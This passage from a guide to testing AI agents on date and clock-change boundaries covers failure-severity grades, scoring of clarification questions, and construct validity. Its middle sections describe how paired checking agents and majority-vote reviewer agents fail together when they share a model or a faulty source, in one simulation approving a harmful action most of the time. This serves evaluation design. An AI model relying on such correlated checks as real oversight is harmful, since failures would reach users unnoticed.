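A reminder that arrives an hour early and a missed court deadline are both one-hour errors. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations of an agent's rules as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The same grades can work for date failures:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The user can easily put it right | A private reminder rings an hour early |
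| Medium | It costs money or affects other people, but they can recover | A client waits an hour for a call |
| High | The harm is serious or permanent | A company misses a legal deadline |

The tester should write the grades into the answer key before the runs and report the number of failures at each grade. A weighted total can mislead, since eight failures graded low and two graded high both add up to 2. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

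The grade can also depend on what the agent reports, since a user who learns of a failure early may still have time to fix it.

### Scoring requests for clarification

Sometimes an agent should ask a question instead of answering. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and stops or asks a person. The tester also has to count unnecessary questions, as with the ambiguous meeting requests described earlier.

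The paired design helps here. On 14 March 2027, "02:30 does not exist tonight. Should I run the backup at 03:30?" is a good question if the user has not stated a rule. On 7 March, the same question is a mistake. The tester should therefore mark questions separately for each date:

| | The user has to decide | The agent has enough information |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | Warranted question | Unnecessary question |
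| The agent does not ask | Missed question, unless the stakes are low and it states its choice | Correct |

*CLEAT* (2026) found that methods which asked about equally often could differ substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a question. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user for something the task needs, such as information or approval. It excludes doubts in the model's private reasoning, web searches and optional follow-up questions. *LHAW* (2026) separately marks repeated questions and questions whose answers are already in the task. For date tests, asking what day it is should count as unnecessary if the agent has a working clock tool.

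An option such as UNKNOWN, recommended earlier for arithmetic questions, can help here too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received a warning that a tool's response was wrong. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2% when the warning included evidence, but had no effect when it didn't. The instructions should offer this option on both dates, so the tester can see whether the agent also uses it when nothing is wrong.

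### When every copy fails in the same hour

The hour that New York's clocks skip is 1/8,760 of a year, or 0.011%. An agent that fails only in that hour looks almost perfect on average, but every copy of it may fail at the same time.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each attempts one job an hour. If 10,000 of the year's 87.6 million jobs fail, the success rate is 99.989%. Spread evenly, the failures would come about once an hour, which a single employee could handle. If they all occurred at 02:30 on 14 March, the success rate would be the same, but the company would have 10,000 failures in one night and none for the rest of the year. Clocks across the European Union change at 01:00 UTC, so a fault in handling the change could affect several countries at once.

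Adding a second agent to check the first may not help. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents were copies of one small Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. With that overlap, if each copy fails 10% of the time, both fail on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

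Different models can still share a clock or a time-zone database. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who decide by majority vote. When all three relied on the same faulty source, they approved a harmful action 97.3% of the time with one model and 96.8% with different models. With separate sources, the figure was 6.7%. The researchers programmed the faults, so these rates do not apply to real agents, but real agents can also fail together when they share a source. Three agents that read release 2026a of the time-zone database will all give the old offset for Vancouver.

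Testers should report the failure rate for each boundary date as well as the average over the year. They should also estimate how many copies of the agent would reach each date together, which components those copies share, and whether people could deal with all the failures in time. Running 50 copies through the clock change at once can reveal further problems, such as all of them retrying a payment at 03:00.

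### Do date tests predict reliability in general?

A good score might mean that an agent is careful, or only that it has a good date library. Careful agents look up rules that may have changed, notice when two sources disagree and report what they could not do. These habits should help with tax rates, prices and software versions as well as dates. But an updated time-zone database can quickly remove many failures without making the agent any better at other work.

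Researchers call this construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. A test's scores should predict performance in real use, and they should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not unrelated ones. A plausible test can fail the first of these requirements. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a study in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled real clinical records.

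A simple correlation would not be enough either, because strong models tend to do well on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to think any of them measures a specific ability. A better study would calculate each agent's score gap between ordinary and boundary dates, then test the same agents on exceptions unrelated to time, such as a changed tax rate, a renamed product or a full disk. If, among agents with similar ordinary scores, a smaller date gap predicts fewer failures on those tasks, the date tests measure something more general. With 30 agents, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.37 to be statistically significant, and several versions of one model should not count as separate agents.

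An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could give half the agents a better date library and train the other half to check their sources and report failures honestly, using no examples about time. If the library improves only the date scores, those scores depend largely on tools. If the training improves date tasks and other tasks alike, the scores on both probably share a cause. The researchers would also need to follow the agents in real use for several months and count the failures that users found.

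None of the studies described here has done this. Until one does, a date score is good evidence only about dates under the test's conditions. The results most likely to carry over to other work are how often an agent checks a rule before using it and how often it reports its own failures, so testers should publish these separately from the number of correct dates.
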